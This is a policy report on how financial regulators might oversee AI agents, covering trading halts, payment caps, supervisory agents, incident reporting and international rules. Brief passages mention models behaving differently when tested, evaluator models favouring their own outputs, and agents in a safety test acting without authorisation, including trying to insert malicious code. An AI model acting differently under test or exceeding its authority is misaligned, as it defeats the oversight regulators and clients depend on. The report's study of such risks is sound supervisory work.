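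The five-second pause in May 2010 is the best argument for trading halts. It gave buyers time to return, and the price of the futures contracts recovered as soon as trading resumed. But the pause applied only to those contracts, and the prices of many individual shares swung most sharply afterwards. A halt on trading by agents would therefore have to cover linked markets, including some in other countries.

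A halt can also cause the selling it is meant to stop. Traders who know that the market will close after a 7% fall have a reason to sell at 6%. China introduced a market-wide halt on 4 January 2016, with a 15-minute pause at 5% and closure at 7%. The market fell to both limits that day and again on 7 January, when it was open for less than half an hour in total. The authorities suspended the system after four days. Agents could make this worse, because any agent that reads the exchange's rules can calculate how close the limit is.

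Investors who need cash cannot sell in a halted market. A pension fund that owes a payment by the end of the day may have to sell something else, which spreads the selling to another market. Halting individual shares can cause a similar problem. According to SEC staff, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds on 24 August 2015. The pauses made it difficult to value funds that held paused shares.

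Stopping only the faulty agents would avoid some of this, but someone has to identify them first. EU rules already require firms to record which algorithm made an investment decision. This helps, but the record identifies only the firm's own algorithm, not the supplier's model behind it. An exchange might see 40 algorithms selling without knowing that they all run on the same model. Removing agents can also remove buyers, as happened when automated traders withdrew in 2010.

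Nagaraj and Lee are more pessimistic. They find that only prevention works against irreversible harm, extend this result to the whole financial system, and conclude that authorities have to limit dependence on any one model in advance. They assume that nobody can intercept an agent's action. This fits a payment to a thief better than a share sale, which an exchange can cancel, or a bank run, which a central bank can sometimes stop by lending.

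### Slowing deposits and spreading dependence

A central bank could also cut off agents' access to money. Denton discusses this in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog that gives his own views. He writes that payments pass through a small number of banks and card networks, which could refuse an agent's transactions. He suggests registering the accounts that agents control, capping the number and value of their payments, and preparing powers to block them in an emergency. The restrictions would be easy to relax if the fears proved exaggerated.

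A daily cap on how much each agent can move would directly slow a run. If 200,000 customers of the bank with £10 billion of deposits use agents, and each agent can move up to £5,000 a day, the agents can withdraw at most £1 billion a day. The bank has £2 billion in cash, so it gains two days to borrow. A customer who needs to move more, for example to buy a house, could approve the payment herself.

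The cap fails if the bank can't tell an agent from the customer, as when the agent logs in with the customer's password. Barr therefore wants strict authentication and proof of consent for each action. Denton acknowledges that agents could use cryptocurrencies to bypass banks, but expects exchanges between crypto and ordinary money to remain a point of control. Neither measure would stop frightened people from withdrawing money themselves.

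Limits on withdrawals can also start a run. From 2014, US rules allowed certain money market funds, which many companies use like bank accounts, to block withdrawals when their easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. In March 2020, investors withdrew faster from funds that were approaching this level, and the SEC abolished these blocks in 2023. A cap that always applies is safer in this respect than one that begins in a crisis, because investors can't avoid it by withdrawing early.

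Breeden also asked whether designers could build public policy goals into agents' objectives. An agent might, for example, sell more slowly when the market is under stress. This would conflict with a wealth manager's duty to its clients, who could lose money because their agents waited while others sold. The firm could hardly accept such an objective unless the law required it of every competitor.

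Spreading dependence across suppliers avoids that conflict but costs more. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often give the same wrong answers, so if a regulator required firms to use three suppliers, the models' errors might be far from independent. The requirement could also push firms towards weaker products.

For outages, Breeden suggests considering whether important firms need completely separate backup systems or the ability to rebuild their core systems quickly from scratch. She also mentions arrangements that would let one institution provide another's basic services, citing a 2022 Ukrainian programme called Power Banking. Such arrangements would help after a cyberattack or failed update at one bank, but less so if the bank taking over relied on the same AI supplier, so the partners would have to compare their suppliers before signing.

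Authorities can look for these dangers in advance with exercises that run in several rounds. The Bank of England has asked financial firms how they would respond to a shock, told them what the others had done, and asked again. A single round would miss the second wave of selling, which is where *n* appears. Firms could put their actual agents through such an exercise after each update. But Breeden notes that some models behave differently when tested, so a calm result would not guarantee that the agents would act the same way in a real fall.

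## Can regulators keep up?

Regulators mostly check firms at intervals or after something has gone wrong, so they would probably learn of a fault in an agent's work long after it began. They are building AI tools to shorten that delay, but they disagree about whether they also need new rules for agents.

### What regulators see, and when

Firms send regulators periodic returns, standard reports on matters such as capital and complaints. Examiners look more closely at a limited number of firms each year, and enforcement cases follow serious failures, often years later. Mills calls today's supervision largely episodic and document-based. A firm interprets its obligations and submits evidence, and a supervisor reads it and decides whether to ask for more.

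UK firms report complaints to the FCA every six months, within 30 business days of the end of each period. Suppose the wealth manager's agents make 4,000 recommendations a day and start getting 0.5% wrong on the first day of a period. By the time the figures reach the FCA, about 155 working days later, the agents will have made about 3,100 wrong recommendations. Even then, the report may not reveal much, because many clients won't have noticed a loss and nothing in the report links complaints to a misread phone note.

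Firms must also report serious problems to the FCA promptly, without waiting for the next return. That helps only if the firm has found the problem and is willing to report it. In March 2010, AXA Rosenberg told SEC staff about the error in its model. An employee had found the error nine months earlier, and the firm disclosed it only after learning that an examination was coming. The SEC examined about 15% of registered investment advisers in its 2020 financial year. At that rate, an average adviser would wait more than six years between examinations, although the SEC examines riskier firms more often.

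Some faults are too small for any one firm to notice. Suppose 50 wealth managers each receive about 100 complaints a month, with a standard deviation of 10, and a faulty update to a model they all use adds eight complaints at each. A firm that receives 108 complaints has no reason to investigate. But the total across all 50 firms rises from 5,000 to 5,400, and the standard deviation of that total is only about 71 if the firms' complaints are otherwise independent. A regulator with monthly data from every firm would see an increase of more than five standard deviations.

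A market fall and a problem with a shared AI model could both raise complaints at many firms at once. To tell them apart, the regulator would have to compare firms that use the model with firms that don't, so it needs to know which model each supplier's product uses. Six-monthly returns were not designed for this kind of comparison. Mills therefore treats timely, structured data from firms as a condition for the rest of his proposals.

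### The number of firms to cover

The FCA has roughly 5,000 staff and already oversees around 40,000 firms. In 2028 it will also take over anti-money-laundering supervision of about 60,000 legal and accounting firms, according to National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026). A two-day review of each of these additional firms would take 120,000 working days, or about 545 people for a year. The FCA will supervise whether these firms check their clients and report suspicious transactions, but the new role won't make it responsible for an audit agent that accepts a forged invoice.

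The FCA already receives about a billion rows of data a day on wholesale markets, far more than people could read. The Cambridge survey found that regulators lag behind firms in adopting AI. Regulators therefore have to use less automation to examine firms' automated work than the firms use to produce it.

### An agent for the supervisor

Mills proposes an *agentic supervisory model*, in which the regulator's own agents monitor firms continuously and bring problems to human supervisors. The agents would speed up ordinary work on individual firms and look for patterns across firms, such as similar complaints at companies that use the same AI model.

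If the FCA asked the wealth manager to show that its portfolio agent is safe, the FCA's own agent might at first only summarise the documents. A more autonomous version would compare them with the FCA's expectations, notice that the firm's 600 test files included no one close to retirement, and suggest a question. The most autonomous version Mills describes would draft the formal request and wait for a supervisor to approve it. He would stop short of the observer role, so that people still decide whether to intervene.

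The FCA says it is carrying out six of Mills's seven recommendations, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). It is building a "market first responder" agent to supervise about 9,000 small firms that report wholesale transactions, and separate tools for the 60,000 legal and accounting firms. The Paypers reports that the FCA released its rulebook in a form software can read in August 2026 and is working on a similar way to collect data from firms. The competition regulator has a tool that scans public tenders for signs of bid-rigging and plans agents that look for harm to consumers.

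These descriptions explain what the tools are for, but the FCA does not appear to have published how many problems they find or how many false alarms they raise. The number of false alarms could determine whether the tools save any work. If the first responder agent flagged one row in 100,000, it would raise 10,000 alerts a day, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would occupy more than 200 people. The FCA would have to group and rank the alerts or make the agent less sensitive, and either choice would hide some real cases.

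More monitoring can also change how firms behave. Mills warns that the FCA will need to set its tolerances so that closer monitoring does not discourage reasonable risk-taking. A wealth manager that expects the FCA to question it every time its agent departs from the average portfolio might make all its clients' portfolios more alike, which would increase the risk of firms selling at the same time.

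Mills expects that supervisors' agents will eventually exchange information directly with firms' agents. Each side would need to verify the other's identity and authority, and both would need to use the same definitions. If one firm counts a blocked order as an error and another does not, their figures can reach the regulator instantly and still be misleading. Large firms could probably connect first, while a two-person advice firm may need to report on a simple form for years.

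### When the regulator's model has the same blind spots

Firms told Mills that they depend on a small group of US-based models, and the FCA may well choose from the same group. If it does, its agent could misread the same phone notes that the wealth manager's agent misread, and find the file in order.

The problem is worse than an ordinary test of the tool would suggest, because the regulator sees only what has already passed the firm's checks. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 errors are easy, so that any current model catches 90% of them, and 100 are hard, so that any model catches 10%. In a test on all 1,000, the regulator's tool would catch

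900 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.1 = 820

But if the firm has already run a similar reviewing model, only 90 easy errors and 90 hard ones are left. The regulator's tool would catch 81 of the easy errors and 9 of the hard ones, or half the total. A regulator that relied on the test would believe it was catching 82% of the errors that reached it.

A model may also rate text more highly when it resembles the model's own output. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that language models tended to rate their own summaries above those of other models or people, even where human judges saw no difference. The study used summaries of news articles, so the size of the effect on compliance reports is unknown. But a firm that wrote its submissions with the same model the FCA used to review them might gain an unintended advantage.

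Regulators can depend less on models by using evidence that needs little interpretation. For example, a transaction record shows that a 64-year-old client still has 65% of her money in shares, regardless of how an agent interpreted her phone note. The record can't settle whether the portfolio suits her, but a person can use it to decide which files to read. Complaints and losses depend even less on a model's interpretation, but they arrive late, because a client with too many shares loses nothing until shares fall.

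The FCA could also plant the same difficult files in tests at several firms and in its own system. If every model made the same mistake, the FCA would have found a shared weakness before any client lost money. Mills recommends that the FCA's AI Lab, which helps firms test their systems, build the expertise to evaluate models itself, so that the regulator does not have to rely on what firms and developers tell it.

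### What a report of a near miss should contain

On 19 October 2026, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said that existing rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near misses, Legal 500 reports. A near miss could be an order for £100,000 that a hard limit blocked. Much will depend on how the FCA interprets "significant", because a threshold based on size, for example, would miss 900 slightly unsuitable sales with a single cause.

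A count of incidents doesn't reveal how often agents go wrong, because

incidents reported = actions × error rate × share noticed × share reported

Suppose one firm's agents take a million actions a year with an error rate of 0.1%, and the firm notices and reports 60% of the errors. It files 600 reports. Another firm's agents take 100,000 actions with an error rate of 1%, and the firm notices and reports 6% of the errors. It files only 60 reports, although its agents are wrong ten times as often. A regulator that investigated the firm with more reports would choose the one with the lower error rate and the better reporting.

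Aviation has the same difficulty. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system in which pilots and others report unsafe events in return for limited protection from penalties. It has helped identify many hazards, but NASA warns that the number of voluntary reports can't show how common an event is.

*The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, proposes that reports record the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the problem was contained and what harm followed. These details would help other firms recognise the same failure. To estimate an error rate, the FCA would also need to know how much work the agent did and how much of it the firm checked. The table below shows what a fuller report from the wealth manager might contain.

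| Item | Example | Use to the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Task and limits | Review pension files, sell up to £60,000 per client | Separates bad judgement from exceeding authority |
| Failure and duration | Misread retirement dates for three days | Gives the time to detection |
| How the firm found it | An adviser's random check | Shows whether a control worked or a client complained first |
| Model and version | Supplier, underlying model, date of last update | Connects cases at different firms |
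| Volume | 12,000 pension files that quarter | Shows how many clients the fault could reach |
| Random checks | 600 files checked, three errors found | Allows an estimate of the error rate |
| Harm and repair | Losses, clients contacted, trades reversed | Shows whether the firm found everyone affected |

If reviewers notice 70% of errors, three errors in 600 checks suggest a rate of

3 ÷ (600 × 0.7) ≈ 0.7%

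With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.15% to 2.1%. If 20 firms used the same agent for the same work and each reported the same result, the FCA would have 60 errors in 12,000 checks, and the range would narrow to roughly 0.55% to 0.92%. No firm could learn this alone, so firms would have to send the FCA the results of random checks regularly, including for quarters with no errors, because reports filed only after a failure would make agents look worse than they are.

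Official definitions from AI security don't fit financial work well. On 16 October three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, published voluntary practices for *control incidents*, in which a highly capable agent, without being told to, takes a significant action that breaches the limits of its task or of human oversight. An agent that misreads a retirement date and sells within its limit breaches neither, so a financial regulator that used this definition would miss the errors its firms are most likely to make.

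Test results can't replace reports from firms. In July the UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to find the limits of what the agents could do, so the 8% rate is weak evidence of how often a bank's payments agent would act without authorisation.

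A duty to report would also strengthen firms' existing incentive not to look too hard for errors. The FCA could weaken this incentive by treating prompt reports leniently and penalising firms whose clients find errors that reasonable checks would have caught. It would also have to publish what it learns, without naming the firms, so that wealth managers can learn from each other's near misses.

Some incidents will affect many firms at once, and Mills recommends that the UK authorities agree in advance who would lead the response, when to escalate it and how to communicate, then rehearse the plan. Without such a plan, the FCA, the Bank of England and the data protection regulator could each spend the first hours after a supplier fails asking firms for the same information.

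### The dispute over new rules

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public and the financial system to "potential serious harm", as Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* reports. The committee wanted AI-specific stress tests and practical guidance on consumer protection and managers' responsibilities.

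The Bank rejected the charge in April. Breeden wrote that it was running scenario analysis and simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* also cites its 2023 principles on model risk, which apply to any technology but take account of AI, and notes that AI is among its supervisory priorities for 2026. This shows that the Bank was active, but the committee could still reply that studying a risk and listing it as a topic for discussion does not change firms' obligations.

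Breeden moved closer to the committee's position in June, when she said that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She added that authorities must keep asking whether rules that apply to any technology are enough, and that more sophisticated arrangements for governance and accountability "may be needed". CNA took the speech as a signal that the Bank wanted bespoke AI regulation, but her wording was more cautious.

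Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued in November 2026 that delegation is an old problem and that existing rules can handle it. He has a good case within a single firm. A wealth management firm has always relied on people whose thoughts it can't inspect, and the law holds it responsible for choosing, instructing and checking them. If its AI agent misreads a client's retirement date, the rules on suitable advice already apply to the advice that results.

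The comparison with delegation is weaker when the market falls even though every firm has delegated well. In a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall warned that trading algorithms based on deep learning could amplify shocks. He wanted firms to test them alongside other algorithms and set tightly monitored limits on them. Existing rules could require much of that testing, so his position and Breeden's are closer than they look. But somebody would still have to decide what to do when the combined result was bad.

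The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, takes a third position. He told the Treasury Committee on 13 October that the FCA's priority was to use its existing powers to the full, and he did not ask for new ones. The FCA can already restrict a firm's activities, order an independent review at the firm's expense and require compensation. It could stop the wealth manager from using its agent if it learned that the agent was misreading phone notes, so in a case like this the regulator lacks information more than authority.

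The FCA's authority is weaker over companies that supply AI to financial firms. The UK can designate *critical third parties*, suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system, and regulators can then directly oversee those suppliers' services to firms. A supplier whose faulty update harms clients at 50 small wealth managers might never meet that test. Mills suggests that the FCA consider asking the government to widen these powers. He also suggests letting the FCA directly use the consumer-protection powers in a 2024 law on digital markets, since it now relies on the competition regulator to use them.

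Mills told the *Financial Times* that the FCA would need greater authority to keep up with AI, which he called "an arms race", according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). Rathi accepts that the regulatory perimeter may eventually have to move, but regards that as a question for Parliament and society.

The speed of AI development is a reason to avoid detailed rules, but also a reason not to wait. PYMNTS's *FCA Boss Warns AI is Moving Faster Than The Law* (2026) reports that Rathi said in June that "legislation will never keep up" with technology and that traditional rule-making would no longer work in some areas. He said buy-now-pay-later lenders took about six years to come under the FCA's authority. A detailed rule for today's agents could be obsolete before it took effect. But if a regulator waited for proof of harm and then needed six years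 to act, consumers would be exposed to agents launched in 2026 until at least 2032.

Even rules that need no new law take time. The Consumer Duty started 26 months after the FCA first consulted on it. If about 2% of firms give agents broad autonomy today and that share stays low, waiting would do little harm. If it rises to 30% within a year, the FCA would have to rely on guidance and case-by-case intervention for most of the time firms were learning to use these systems. It could prepare by drafting and consulting now on rules that would apply only once autonomy passed a stated level. Mills makes a similar recommendation, to track firms' autonomy and adapt the rules as it increases.

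Most firms at the Bank of England's roundtables saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. These firms know their systems best, but they would also bear the cost of complying with the rules. A parliamentary committee's inquiry has so far led to guidance from the FCA on good and poor practice, including 20 short case studies. The FCA also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" for firms and policymakers, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*.

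### The EU, Singapore and the United States

The EU has chosen detailed legislation. Its AI Act lists high-risk uses, which in finance include assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. The duties for these uses now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. Developers will have to design such systems so that people can oversee them, and firms will have to assign competent staff, monitor the results and keep logs for at least six months. These duties would clearly apply to an agent that decides on personal loans. Portfolio management and trading are not on the list, so the agent handling the early retirement would mainly fall under the EU's existing investment rules.

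Singapore relies on guidance that explicitly covers agents. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, its financial regulator, proposed guidelines for all financial institutions. Each institution would list its uses of AI, rate them by possible impact, complexity and how far it relies on them, and apply controls to match. In January 2026 another Singapore authority published a voluntary framework for agents in any industry. It asks organisations to limit an agent's powers before using it and to make specific people accountable for it. A wealth manager would find more practical instruction in Singapore's guidance than in the AI Act, but less certainty about what happens if the firm fails to follow it.

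US regulators apply adviser and broker duties that were written before AI agents existed, and expectations such as FINRA's on supervision. The banking agencies have left agents out of their model guidance. This approach avoids rules that become outdated, but firms may learn what counts as adequate control only when a regulator penalises someone for lacking it. Mondaq describes the UK's position as "mid-Atlantic", with fewer detailed rules than the EU and firmer expectations than the US.

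Participants at the Bank's roundtables said these differences raised international firms' compliance costs, slowed adoption and prevented firms from using the same AI system across borders. A bank that runs one lending agent in Frankfurt and London might apply the EU's duties in both cities to avoid maintaining two versions. EU law would then shape how the agent treats British borrowers. If the agent's supplier issued a faulty update, each country's regulator would see only its own firms' errors. The regulators could combine their evidence quickly only if they had already agreed on what a report should contain.
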